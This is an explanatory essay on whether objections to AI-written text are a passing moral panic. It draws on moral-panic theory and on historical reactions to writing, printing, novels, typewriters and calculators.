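# Moral panic and normalisation: will objections to AI-written text fade?

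## What is a moral panic, and what is supposed to happen after one?

In sociology, a moral panic is a rapid rise in public alarm over a perceived threat to shared values, where the alarm is out of proportion to the harm. Some writers call it a technology panic when the perceived threat is a new technology. Novels, radio, comic books and television all met with alarm, and most people now find the old warnings quaint. A common argument is that the current objections to AI-written text (text whose wording comes mostly from generative AI, whoever signs it) are another such panic and will pass as the earlier ones did.

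In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) describe generative AI as software that produces new text, images and music from simple prompts. Researchers had worked on such software for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free, on 30 November 2022. Grady and Castro say it reached 100 million users within two months. Anyone with a browser could get an essay, a cover letter or a short story in seconds. People also use chatbots to edit or partly reword their own drafts, which produces AI-assisted text.

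### Cohen's model and the five criteria

The British debate about moral panics began with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972), which examined the reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose members scuffled in seaside resorts in the early 1960s. One newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history".

Cohen drew a general sequence from the case. A condition, an episode or a group of people comes to look like a threat to a society's values and interests. The mass media present it in a stylised, stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take up positions against it, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. Then the condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen called the people cast as villains folk devils.

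The argument about AI-written text depends on that last step, for which Cohen allowed more than one outcome. Some panics leave nothing behind except folklore, while others change the law, social policy or a society's picture of itself. Only the alarm always ends. In an introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen called a panic "self-limiting, temporary and spasmodic" by definition. Calling the objections to AI-written text a moral panic is therefore no evidence that they will fade, because fading is part of the term's meaning and someone must first show that the term fits.

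The usual checklist for identifying a moral panic comes from Goode and Ben-Yehuda's *Moral Panics* (2009; first edition 1994). Its five criteria, as Critcher sets them out in *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008), are concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility.

Concern is heightened worry that shows up in polls, press coverage and lobbying. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida in 1981, campaigners claimed that 1.5 million American children went missing every year, and polls in the mid-1980s found widespread worry about child safety. Hostility means people single out a group as an enemy of respectable society. An extreme case in Goode and Ben-Yehuda is Canudos, a religious settlement in north-eastern Brazil whose members, as far as anyone could tell, were breaking no criminal law. The army destroyed it in 1897, killing thousands and burning all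 5,000 homes.

Consensus requires at least some agreement, across society or within a definite part of it, that the threat is real and serious. Opposition to American horror comics came close to consensus around 1950. The Catholic Church, magazines such as *Time* and *Look* and the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham all condemned them, and some towns burned them in public. Disproportion means that concern exceeds what the objective harm warrants. In the "white slave" scare of the early twentieth century, American newspapers reported that Asian conspirators were kidnapping country women into prostitution, but according to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, nobody found a single case at the time. The last criterion, volatility, means that a panic erupts and subsides quickly. Britain's first panic about mugging, in 1972 and 1973, lasted 13 months.

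Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the checklist omits two things that mattered to Cohen. One is the moral element, including the soul-searching that goes with these episodes. The other is the belief that the conduct is a symptom of a wider malaise ("It's not just this"). These help to separate a panic from an ordinary complaint. A teacher who objects that a chatbot's essay gives no evidence of what the pupil knows is making a practical point about marking, while a columnist who reads the same essay as a sign that a civilisation has given up thinking is treating it as a symptom of the kind Garland describes.

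### Two cycles of technology panic

Cohen's study of the Mods and Rockers was about delinquency, and it does little to explain why people greet one new medium after another with nearly the same warnings. Orben (2020) offers an explanation in four stages in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. The title compares psychologists to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder uphill for ever.

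In the first stage of the cycle, panic creation, a technology spreads and takes up more of children's time. Many people believe that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it, a view known as technological determinism. They readily link the new device to whatever already seems to be going wrong, such as juvenile crime in the 1950s or teenage depression in the 2010s. Critics nearly always think the danger is to other people, usually the young, rather than to themselves.

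The next stage is political outsourcing. Politicians gain by defending children against an industry, and a gadget is an easier target than structural inequality. But they do not know how the gadget affects people, so they turn to scientists for reassurance or a remedy. Scientists gain money and prestige from studying the question.

Orben calls the third stage wheel reinvention. Researchers have no theory that carries over from one medium to the next, so they begin each time with the crudest question, whether the new medium harms children. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children in a study were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and likened their habit to a chronic alcoholic's. Later researchers asked much the same question about comic books, television, video games and social media. The work on each medium slowly improves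 as researchers start to ask which children are affected, which content matters, and whether the medium causes children's troubles or attracts children who are already troubled, but they return to the crude question when a new technology arrives.

In the last stage, "no progress and a new panic", the research findings come too late and are too inconsistent to guide policy. The public starts worrying about a newer technology, and the old one becomes an ordinary part of life.

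Orben asks why research fails to settle panics, not whether the fears were true. The cycle would look the same if some of them were. Alarm about radio faded without evidence having calmed it, and Orben thinks it is only a matter of time before somebody invents a seriously harmful technology. The model fits AI-written text only loosely, because it concerns children's leisure, whereas a dispute over who wrote an essay, an article or a novel concerns work and credit.

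The "Tech Panic Cycle" has a different purpose, which is to advise lawmakers. Grady and Castro wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. In the first stage, Trusting Beginnings, few people know the technology and fear is low, until critics raise the alarm. In the second, Rising Panic, politicians repeat the fears, threatened industries encourage them and journalists compete for the most frightening version, until fear peaks at what the report calls the height of hysteria. In the third, Deflating Fears, the public starts using the tool and sees that many of the predicted harms have not happened. In the fourth, Moving On, people mock the old fears and the critics find a new target. In May 2023 Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage, short of the peak, and advised governments to pause new laws aimed directly at it until the fourth.

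That is an argument for regulatory restraint, but the history in the report supports it less well than its authors suppose. They date the height of alarm about printed fiction to between 1863 and 1897, about four centuries after Gutenberg's press, so a legislator who followed their advice would have waited a very long time for the alarm to pass. In their account of recorded music, the American musicians' union banned its members from recording in 1942 and agreed to wind the ban down in return for royalties. Fears subsided after that, which makes the episode at least as much a settled dispute about money as a passing panic.

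The two accounts also disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Orben draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are plain, society depends on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting for the alarm to pass would therefore leave the technology harder to control. Orben prefers early decisions that governments monitor and correct as evidence comes in.

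### The adoption curve

Both cycles tie alarm to the spread of a technology. The standard description of that spread comes from the American communication scholar Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Plot the share of people who use a new product against time and the line tends to form an S, flat at first, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Rogers divided users by the order in which they join: innovators (the first 2.5 per cent), early adopters (13.5), the early majority (34), the late majority (34) and laggards (the last 16). The simplest equation for such a curve is

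dp/dt = r · p · (1 − p),

where p is the share of eventual users who have already adopted and r sets the pace. Growth is slow when p is near zero, because there are few users for others to copy. It slows again as p nears one, because few people remain to join, and it is fastest at one half.

Rogers's curve describes use, not opinion, so its link to alarm is an inference. While only innovators have a tool, hardly anyone has heard of it. As use climbs, many people meet its effects, or read about them, before they have tried it themselves, so they have little experience against which to check a frightening story. Later, most people are users and can judge for themselves. Alarm should therefore peak while use is rising and fall as the curve flattens.

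The history of radio supports the first half of this better than the second. According to figures in Orben, Americans owned 1.5 million sets in 1923, 17 million in 1932 and 44 million in 1940, and worry grew along with ownership. But about nine in ten New York households already had a radio in 1936, five years before Preston published her findings on addiction, so widespread ownership had not calmed everyone. ChatGPT's early adoption was also far faster than radio's, which left teachers, editors and researchers less time to form a view before many people were using it.

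### The trouble with "disproportion"

The claim of disproportion turns "moral panic" from a description into an accusation, and critics of the concept have concentrated on it. Judging that a reaction exceeds the harm requires knowing the harm, which nobody does when a technology is new. Someone who calls the reaction a moral panic at that point has assumed that it is excessive, and may dismiss a sound worry along with the silly ones. The sociologist Philip Jenkins came close to making this mistake. As Garland recounts, Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, and set out to write a similar book about child pornography on the internet. The research persuaded Jenkins that the problem was real and that the public had neglected it.

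Some critics go further and say that analysts compare a reaction only with their own picture of the facts. Others would drop the concept of moral panic. Critcher cites two sociologists, Cornwell and Linders, who concluded from the American LSD scare of the 1960s that the concept was virtually useless as a guide. Goode replied that the scare did involve stereotyping, exaggeration and bogus claims.

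Cohen's introduction to the 1980 edition dealt almost entirely with the Mods and Rockers. In the 2002 introduction, Cohen answered the objection and conceded part of it. Cohen denied that the label implies a problem is imaginary, only that people have exaggerated its extent or importance. Sometimes counting is enough to show this. If a country receives about 200 false asylum claims a year, a newspaper that describes it as flooded with bogus asylum seekers is exaggerating. But Cohen granted that symbolism and emotion can't be turned into comparable statistics, and that sociologists had mostly applied the term to conservative alarms. Cohen thought they should expose under-reaction as well.

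Garland separates the empirical part of the question from the moral part. Evidence can show that a reaction exaggerates how often something happens, how much damage it does or how large a risk it carries. Whether the thing is wrong, and how wrong, is a moral question on which people will continue to disagree, and sociologists have no special standing to overrule them. Garland adds that the field never developed a category for a proportionate reaction, although every claim that a reaction is excessive presupposes one. *Moral panics in social media times* (Aguerri, Gatti and Jiménez, 2025) proposes keeping judgements of proportion and applying them to the media, by comparing the images and rhetoric in circulation with what is known, including victims' own accounts.

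Garland's division suits AI-written text well. Researchers can count how many invented references reach print or how many honest students a school wrongly accuses, but counting can't settle whether a reader is owed a human author. The division also allows a narrower criticism than panic. A school can over-respond, even to a sound worry, if it imposes a ban, rule or punishment that does more harm than it prevents, judged on the evidence available at the time.

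### Four things that can fade

"The objections will fade" can mean at least four things, and they need not happen together.

| What may fade | In the case of AI-written text | Where a change would show |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | News stories, speeches and online quarrels about it | Counts of coverage and posts |
| Disapproval | The belief that using it is wrong, or that the result is worth less | Opinion polls, experiments with readers |
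| Formal rules | Bans, duties to disclose and penalties at schools, journals and employers | Rulebooks and their enforcement |
| Abstention from use | People's refusal to write with generative AI | Surveys of use, studies of published text |

Attention fades first, but its decline is the weakest evidence that objections have faded, because press coverage can drop for a month while people's dislike stays just as strong. Aguerri, Gatti and Jiménez argue that social media have made it harder for any panic to last, because each new outrage displaces the previous one within days, while the underlying anxieties persist and feed the next.

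Rules and institutions created during a panic can outlast public attention by generations. Press interest in missing children declined from 1985, but the national centre that Congress set up in 1984 still operates. The "white slave" scare produced the Mann Act of 1910, which made it a crime to help women cross state lines for prostitution and is still law. The Mann Act shows that a rule can survive even when the original fear was unsound. Other rules last because the fear had some basis. Garland points out that controls against child abuse grew partly out of alarm and have lasted because much of the abuse was real.

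People can also disapprove of a practice without abstaining from it. Millions of American families bought radios while magazines told them that the device was capturing their children. Sociologists use the term "normalisation" for the process by which a practice stops needing explanation or excuse. Behaviour can normalise fully while approval and institutional rules lag behind. Someone who drafts every work email with a chatbot may still think less of a novelist who does the same, and a survey of chatbot use would record the emails but not the disapproval.

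## What did critics fear from writing, print and novels?

People who argue that alarm about new media always passes usually cite a handful of old quotations. Socrates warns that writing will destroy memory, a Venetian friar calls the printing press a whore, a German abbot says that printed books will soon crumble, and moralists blame a novel for a wave of suicides. Most of this comes from real texts, but some of the quotations are taken out of context or attributed to the wrong author. Several of the critics also had better reasons than the people who now quote them for amusement suppose.

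### Plato on writing

The oldest case is in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue that Plato wrote in the early 300s BCE. Near its end, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented arithmetic, geometry, dice and letters, and offered his inventions to King Thamus. In Harold North Fowler's translation (1914), Theuth recommends letters as an "elixir of memory and wisdom". *Phaedrus, Part IV* (2014) explains that the Greek word for "elixir" here, *pharmakon*, can mean a medicine or a poison.

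Thamus thinks writing is a poison. He says that Theuth invented letters, and that his affection for them makes him a poor judge of what they will do to other people. Thamus argues that people who can look a thing up will stop exercising their memories and rely on marks outside themselves. Writing will give them a way of being reminded, which is different from knowing. They will also read a great deal without a teacher, and so will seem to know many things while remaining mostly ignorant. Thamus objects to this false appearance of knowledge as much as to the forgetting.

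Socrates adds a second argument in his own voice, that a written text is like a painting, whose figures look alive but stay silent when someone questions them. The text reaches people whether or not they can understand it, gives them all the same words, and needs its author, whom Socrates calls its father, to defend it when someone attacks it unfairly.

The popular claim that Socrates opposed writing is wrong in several ways. Socrates left no writings. Plato wrote the speech, and we know both arguments only because he wrote them down. In it, Socrates attributes the argument about memory to a mythical king, and Phaedrus promptly teases him for making up Egyptian stories. Elsewhere in the dialogue, Socrates says that writing is shameful only when done badly, and he allows that written notes may help a forgetful old man.

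Plato's dialogue is also not evidence of public alarm. Greeks had used their alphabet for about four centuries by then, and nobody proposed to ban it. Plato had an interest in the matter because he ran a school that taught through conversation, but there is no sign that the school was losing pupils to books.

Nobody can measure what writing did to ancient memories, but later scholars who worked with texts tended to think that the act of writing helped. *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* (Blair, 2003) describes seventeenth-century note-taking manuals that recommended copying out passages, partly because copying fixed them in the mind. That does not refute Thamus, who worried about people consulting a record instead of learning it. Socrates also objected that a text cannot answer questions, which is true of books. A chatbot can answer them, but a person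 who signs an essay that a chatbot composed may be unable to defend it, and Socrates thought a text needed a "father" who could.

### The attack on the Venetian presses

Printing reached Venice in 1469. Within about five years, Filippo de Strata, who belonged to a religious house on the island of Murano, had asked the city's ruler, Doge Nicolò Marcello, to ban it. The historian Alexander Lee tells the story in Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*. Filippo copied and translated manuscripts himself, and his house attached great importance to making them. He attacked the press in a Latin address of 1473 or 1474 and again in an Italian poem some twenty years later. (Lee makes him a Dominican, while the essay *Devilish Commercialisation* makes him a Benedictine.)

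Filippo's famous line that the pen is a virgin and the printing press a whore is genuine. He complained that foreign printers had come to take the scribes' work. He thought that speed and competition filled books with errors, and that barely literate people would use those books to set themselves up as teachers of Latin. He also feared that cheap copies of Ovid would corrupt the young, and that crude Italian translations of the Bible would tempt ordinary people to interpret it without a priest.

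Filippo was frank about the money. He wrote that writing "brings gold for us" and that the true writer was dying of hunger. The philosopher Stephen Hicks quotes the passage as a petition from the Benedictine order, but Filippo wrote it.

Marcello did not ban the press. By 1500 almost 150 Venetian presses had published more than 4,000 editions, about a seventh of Europe's total. The scribes' trade shrank slowly, because some collectors still preferred manuscripts and printing was a risky business. Lee mentions Zacharias Callierges, a Cretan scribe who became a printer and went back to copying when the press failed.

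Filippo was right about the errors in printed books. In 1471 a printer in Bologna published a very inaccurate Ovid, and because it was the first printed edition, readers ignored a far better one published in Rome a few months later. The humanist Niccolò Perotti had already written in 1470 that the books in circulation were so faulty that they would have been better left unprinted. Filippo was also right that print would weaken the Church's control over doctrine, as the Reformation showed, although a Protestant would have seen that as a benefit. Lee leaves open whether the press corrupted anyone's morals.

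Hieronimo Squarciafico, an editor who prepared texts for the Venetian presses, wrote that "Abundance of books makes men less studious". People often repeat the line as the verdict of an enemy of print, but when he set out the complaints against printing in 1481, he gave them to the ghosts of dead authors and had other ghosts speak in its favour.

### An abbot who praised scribes in print

Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim in western Germany, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 for a fellow abbot who wanted to persuade his monks to keep copying books by hand. In the seventh chapter, he answers a monk who asks why he should tire himself out when the press can supply a large library for a modest sum. Trithemius suspects the monk of laziness, then argues that writing on parchment can last a thousand years, while a paper book would last two hundred at best. He adds that printers will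 never print everything, that nobody can find or afford all that they do print, and that they neglect spelling and ornament.

Most of Trithemius's case concerns religious discipline rather than durability. He argues that copying keeps a monk from idle talk, and that what the monk writes sinks into his mind because he lingers over it. He also tells of a devout copyist whose three writing fingers had not decayed when his bones were dug up years later. If monks stopped copying, the abbot would lose a form of religious discipline rather than income.

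Skull and Book (2014) quotes an English version of Trithemius's best-known sentence: "The printed book is made of paper and, like paper, will quickly disappear." The Latin text in Benecchi (2024), *Édition, traduction et commentaire du De laude scriptorum de Jean Trithème*, supports it fairly well, since Trithemius writes in his first chapter that print perishes in a short time. People who quote the sentence seldom add that in the seventh chapter he guesses that print will last two centuries and leaves posterity to judge.

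He was too pessimistic about how long printed books would last. The library catalogue entry for *De laude scriptorum* by Tritheim (the German form of his name) lists surviving copies of the 1494 printing in Brussels, Paris and many other places. His contrast between printed paper and handwritten parchment was also partly false at the time. Needham shows in *Book Production on Paper and Vellum in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries* that printers and scribes both used paper and vellum, a fine parchment.

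Modern writers like to point out that Trithemius had the book printed within two years of finishing it. His works made up 19 of the 53 editions that his printer in Mainz produced. He also followed his own advice, and later had a scribe copy the printed text onto parchment. Some historians have read the treatise as an attack on printing, but Benecchi sides with those who find that too simple. Brann, in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing*, concludes that Trithemius considered the press, on balance, a divinely inspired aid. The book is therefore weak evidence of alarm about printing, and better evidence of a worry about what people lose when they stop doing a laborious task themselves.

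### Too many books

Scholars complained instead that they could not keep up with all the books. In the preface to his *Bibliotheca universalis* (1545), the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner deplored the "confusing and harmful abundance of books" and called on kings, princes and the learned to deal with it. Blair traces the phrase to that preface. Gessner was writing about the state of scholarship, though popular accounts sometimes turn his words into a warning that too much information damages the mind. His remedy was the *Bibliotheca* itself, a catalogue of all known books, which McMahon notes was so large that it added to the abundance.

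Erasmus, the most famous scholar of the age, was angrier. In an article excerpted in Shelf Awareness' *Life in 1500* (2010), Blair quotes his complaint that printers fill the world with books that are "foolish, ignorant, malignant, libelous, mad, impious and subversive". This quotation is also genuine, but it comes from an essay in which Erasmus praises the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius, and Erasmus owed much of his fame to print. He was attacking careless printers and asking for better ones.

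The worry about too many books was also older than the press. The Roman philosopher Seneca mocked people who collected more books than they could read, and in 1255 Vincent of Beauvais, a Dominican encyclopedist, said he had compiled a digest because there were so many books and so little time. In China, printing existed for centuries before anyone thought it caused excess, a point Alexander makes in *Undents, volvelles, and Didymus the Brazen-Gutted*, drawing on Blair's history of the subject.

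Readers and printers responded with tools for finding and choosing what to read. The alphabetical index dated from the thirteenth century, but print made it far more common. Gessner published instructions for making one from movable slips of paper, and suggested saving labour by cutting the entries out of two spare copies of the book. Printers used title pages as advertisements, and some advertised a "most complete" index that the book did not contain. Bibliographies, book reviews and larger reference works followed.

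Some scholars then objected to reference books. One French critic complained in 1722 that all the sciences had shrunk to dictionaries. The Jesuit Jeremias Drexel warned that such books mangled the passages they quoted, though he assumed his readers would have a few at hand.

Venice left its printers almost free until 1515, when it appointed Andrea Navagero to oversee the revision of books. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, the aim was mainly to secure correct editions that would sell, so this early form of licensing addressed one of Filippo's complaints. Elsewhere in Europe, rulers required printers to get permission before publishing, chiefly to control religious and political opinion.

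Copyright grew out of a problem among printers, who in Filippo's day could freely steal a rival's proofs and publish first. Venice began to grant exclusive rights to particular books, including a right granted in 1486 to the historian Marcantonio Sabellico, who despised printers much as Filippo did. In 1710 a British statute gave authors copyright for a limited term. These measures made print more accurate, easier to search and more profitable for authors, but they did not restore the work that scribes had lost.

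### Novels and the *Werther* suicides

In the eighteenth century, the alarm shifted from how people made books to who read them and why. In *The Media’s First Moral Panic*, published in History Today, the sociologist Frank Furedi lists the conditions that critics diagnosed in young people: reading addiction, reading rage, reading fever, reading mania and reading lust. *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th-Century in England* (Vogorinčić, 2008) finds that the English reaction had all the main elements of a moral panic.

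Kelly (1985), *'This Pestiferous Reading'*, gives the fullest account of the English critics, who were clergymen, schoolmasters, reviewers and many people who wrote to magazines. Vicesimus Knox argued in a much-reprinted 1779 essay that the growing number of novels had probably made the age more corrupt. *The Evils of Adultery and Prostitution* (1792), published anonymously, claimed that novels helped explain the increase in both. A correspondent of the *Gentleman's Magazine* mocked a tailor's daughter who talked of swains and sentiments like a lady. In 1821 a Liverpool magazine printed the supposedly true story of a young businessman who went bankrupt because of novels.

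Kelly argues that these moral complaints were mostly about class. Novels dealt with love, property and rank in fashionable society, and commercial libraries were lending them to shopkeepers' families and servants. Professional and middle-class critics feared that their own wives, children and employees would pick up the vices of the aristocracy and lose the habit of work. Some of the magazines that published these attacks were full of the fiction they condemned. Not all the critics were conservatives. Mary Wollstonecraft, the advocate of women's rights, also thought that novels encouraged women to live by sensation.

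In his *Sermons to Young Women* (1766), the preacher James Fordyce recommends Samuel Richardson's novels and, in the same passage, admits of certain notoriously indecent books that "we have not read them". According to BookerTalk's *Life and times of the novel*, Fordyce is hard to take seriously because he admits he has not read the books he is denouncing. Without its context, the quotation makes the critics look sillier than they were.

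Critics' most serious charge was that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose unhappy hero kills himself, had led many readers to do the same. Readers across Europe also adopted Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat. Leipzig, Copenhagen and Italy banned the book and the costume, according to The Local. Some modern accounts treat the suicides as established; The Public Domain Review's *The Joys of Young Werther (1775)*, for example, reports numerous recorded cases within weeks of publication.

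The evidence is much thinner than that. Mellmann (2013), in *Was man wissen kann* ("What one can know"), lists every alleged suicide that earlier scholars had traced and finds 15, two of them from the 1830s. Nearly all rest on somebody else's comment. The earliest is a remark about an unnamed person in a letter of January 1775 by Friedrich Nicolai, who was not a neutral witness, since he published a parody of the novel that same year. In the next, the physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg only asks a friend whether a story is true. Mellmann adds that the book's enemies badly wanted proof, so they would have documented any clear case in detail. The literary scholar Achim Hölter, whose research Mellmann draws on, concluded that there were a few suicides with no proven connection to one another and almost certainly no epidemic.

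A later study, *The 'Werther Effect' of Goethe's Werther* (2023), searched digitised German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers from 1774 onwards. Out of 7,473 results, only 12 articles described particular suicides that imitated the novel. They yielded eight cases that scholars had missed, the last in 1903. The evidence linking a death to the novel was usually a copy near the body or a mention in a note. It was stronger in a few cases, such as that of a young man in Kiel in 1777 who reportedly asked for a burial like Werther's. The newspapers published far more articles about an epidemic of such suicides than about individual cases.

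*Werther* may well have played a part in some suicides, but nobody has shown that it raised their number, and there are no reliable figures from the period to settle the question. Goethe himself came to believe that the novel had contributed to suicides, and wrote about it in 1814. The often-quoted remark that *Werther* caused more suicides than the most beautiful woman in the world is a witticism from 1813, usually credited to Madame de Staël.

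The underlying fear had some basis. Modern research has found that news reports of suicides can lead to further suicides, though the findings on fiction are inconclusive. The bans are harder to defend. Mellmann lists only one case from before Leipzig's ban in January 1775, the one in Nicolai's letter.

### From first alarm to acceptance

We can't measure how long objections to writing took to fade. Plato's is the earliest detailed objection to survive, but he wrote it centuries after Greeks adopted the alphabet, and there is no clear date when they stopped worrying about writing, if they ever did worry.

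Open hostility to the press in Venice began in the early 1470s and lasted perhaps thirty to fifty years. The New York Academy of Medicine's *The Culture of Venetian Print* describes critics such as Filippo as gradually falling quiet while the city adopted printed books. Complaints that there were too many books continued much longer. In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet still feared that the daily growth in their number would return Europe to barbarism.

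How long disapproval of novels took to fade depends on the starting point. Kelly finds disapproval in Britain from the seventeenth century at least. It was strongest between 1770 and 1830 and eased only after the success of Walter Scott, whose first novel appeared in 1814, about 35 years after Knox's essay but well over a century after the first complaints.

Even Scott's success may not mark the end of the alarm, since the Liverpool magazine issued its warning in 1821 and Grady and Castro place the height of the alarm in the second half of the century. Lorenz reprints a 1906 American newspaper article that calls books "the modern narcotic", but its author was probably joking, since the article also suggests that China took to opium because it lacked fiction. Open Forum's *The disreputable birth of the novel* describes how campaigns to promote reading now recommend novels as good for people.

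All these dates come from published writing, so they show roughly when critics stopped writing against print or fiction, but not whether the critics had changed their minds or died.

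## What became of objections to typewriters, calculators, word processors and Wikipedia?

The evidence about typewriters, calculators, word processors and Wikipedia is much better than that about early printing and novels, because government offices left dated files, teachers' organisations wrote down their policies, and researchers ran trials. These tools are also closer to generative AI, because each took over part of the work of writing or thinking, such as forming letters, doing sums or finding facts.

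### Typed letters

By 1874 the gunmaker Remington was selling a typewriter based on the work of Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee inventor. Commercial letters were among its first uses, and *How Typewriters Changed Correspondence* (Walker, 1984) dates its wide adoption to the 1880s and 1890s. The US census listed seven "stenographers and typewriters" in 1870 and about half a million typists in 1920, according to Click Americana's *Typewriters killed penmanship, according to these fed-up critics from 1922 & 1950*.

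American Diplomacy's *Technology and Foreign Affairs* (1997) describes objections to the typewriter. Some people said that typed pages strained the eyes, and cited the growing number of Americans who wore glasses as proof. Others doubted that typed documents were legally valid, since custom recognised only handwriting and print, and legislators had to pass laws to settle the point. The most basic complaint was about manners. A typed letter seemed cold, and less private because a clerk had presumably typed it. Some recipients took it as a hint that they couldn't read handwriting. Around 1900, magazines and newspapers carried arguments on both sides.

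The complaint that typed letters were not private was reasonable while clerks did most of the typing, but it no longer applied once people typed their own letters. Whether a typed letter was rude depended on what people were used to, so no experiment could have settled the question.

The US State Department's files show how slowly typing replaced handwriting there. The Agriculture Department ordered a typewriter in 1878, but the State Department waited until James Blaine's second term as secretary, between 1889 and 1892, and its clerks seldom used the machine for most of the 1890s. They wrote instructions to the London embassy by hand until August 1898, when they switched to typing in the middle of a message. They began typing notes to the Spanish embassy in 1901 and instructions to Lima in 1903.

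Diplomats adopted the typewriter gradually, for some years typing only material that nobody would take personally and writing the rest by hand. The American legation in Madrid got a machine in 1893 and at first used it only for enclosures and for Washington's copies of notes to the Spanish foreign ministry, which received handwritten versions. The British ambassador in Washington, Julian Pauncefote, sometimes sent typed enclosures but wrote his notes by hand well into the new century.

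Typed private letters took longer to gain acceptance. Pessimists Archive's *The Prejudice Against Typewritten Letters* summarises an 1898 article that predicted people would come to accept typed social letters, as they had gummed envelopes. The prediction was right, but the story about envelopes used to support it was false. More than a century before ChatGPT, people were already defending a new way of writing with a doubtful story about an old prejudice.

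In 2023 a reader asked the etiquette column Etiquetteer whether typed personal letters were acceptable, and the columnist replied that it was too late to object to them. The columnist still expected a signature in ink and a handwritten postscript, because handwriting "proves that the writer was personally involved". Etiquette writers still recommend handwriting for condolences and thanks. The old objection has therefore narrowed to occasions when the writer's effort is a large part of the message.

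### Calculators in the classroom

Pocket calculators reached the shops in the early 1970s, and teachers were soon arguing about them. *Computational Skill Is Passe* (The Mathematics Teacher, October 1974) reported a survey of teachers, mathematicians and members of the public. Seventy-two per cent opposed giving every Grade 7 pupil (aged about 12) a calculator to use throughout secondary school. Yet 96 per cent agreed that calculators would allow more realistic problems and so motivate students, which means most of the opponents must have seen some benefit in them.

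Some objections to calculators were about circumstances that soon changed: the machines were expensive, pupils would steal or break them, and nobody carried one all the time. Others predicted that pupils would depend on calculators and become mentally lazy. Researchers could partly test that prediction by comparing classes taught with and without calculators, then testing both groups without them.

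The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American association of mathematics teachers, endorsed calculators while some teachers still objected to them. In *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom* (1979), it encouraged their use "as instructional aids and computational tools". In April 1986 it went further and recommended them "at all levels" of school mathematics. Rothman (1986), in *Math*, describes teachers demonstrating outside the Washington hotel where the council was meeting, with signs that read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained".

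John Saxon, who led the protest, published back-to-basics mathematics textbooks in Oklahoma and so had a commercial interest in the older method. In the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, he accepted calculators in high school and perhaps in junior high, but argued that younger children needed years of "dog work" to acquire a sense of number. A fourth-grade teacher in Santa Ana had pupils use calculators to plan a $25 restaurant meal, including tax and tip, and said they would have got lost in the addition on paper. The newspaper reported that between 20 and 50 per cent of elementary classes made some use of calculators, more than a decade after prices had collapsed. Marilyn Suydam, an education professor who had reviewed the research, blamed resistance from parents and teachers, and noted that some parents who opposed calculators were demanding that schools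 buy computers.

By then there was a good deal of research on calculators. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981), a review of that year's work, had already found that most studies showed no significant difference in achievement, and complained that many people ignored the evidence when giving their opinions.

The best-known synthesis began as a doctoral thesis, Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, which Ray Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, turned into a journal article in 1986. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies by putting them on a common scale. The usual measure is the effect size,

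d = (average score with calculators − average score without) ÷ standard deviation,

where the standard deviation describes how widely pupils' scores are spread. A positive figure favours the calculator group. Hembree pooled 79 research reports, which yielded 529 such effects on achievement and attitude. Each study compared pupils who used calculators during ordinary lessons with pupils who covered the same material without them.

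When calculators accompanied traditional teaching, the average pupil's paper-and-pencil skills improved, both in exercises and in problem solving, contrary to the fear that calculators would make minds lazy. Pupils with calculators also liked mathematics more and were more confident in their ability. The exception was Grade 4 (about age nine or ten), where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills.

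That exception matters, because Saxon and others were most worried about young children. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, synthesised 53 later studies and did not find the same harm. Average pupils from kindergarten to Grade 8 did neither better nor worse on basic operations when tested without a calculator. But Brookings' *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* notes that fewer than a fifth of the studies in the published version of Ellington's work included pupils in Grade 4 or below, and that Ellington advised limiting calculators in the early grades to experiments and the development of concepts. The two syntheses were also less independent than they look, because Dessart supervised both theses.

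The trials also compared classes only over a limited period, and Ellington found too little data to say much about whether pupils retained their skills. Some critics described a slower change. In NCTM's *Groping and Hoping for a Consensus on Calculator Use* (1999), the Alaskan teacher Kim Mackey quotes Anthony Gardiner, a British mathematician who had marked thousands of competition papers. Gardiner thought arithmetical fluency had collapsed within ten years even among the best students, and that pupils now cared only about the number on the display. This is one experienced marker's impression of a period in which much else in British schools changed, but a comparison of classes over a term or a year could not refute it.

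The editor of that 1999 issue wrote that there was still no consensus after more than 25 years. More than 360 readers had sent in their views, and none wanted calculators kept out of schools entirely. They disagreed about when children should start using them. Of these readers, 69 would make calculators available from the end of kindergarten, while 38 would wait until after Grade 8. One contributor, Anthony Ralston, proposed abolishing paper-and-pencil arithmetic in elementary schools and teaching far more mental arithmetic instead.

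Dessart and two colleagues offered a more modest rule in the same issue. They would scold a pupil who reached for a calculator to find 3 × 4, suggest paper for 27 × 340, and insist on a calculator for 2.7568 × 345.8972, after the pupil had made a rough estimate. In 2005 the council adopted a new statement that stressed "balance" between calculators and written work. *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms* (Cavanagh, 2005) discusses the statement alongside years of complaints that the council had neglected basic skills.

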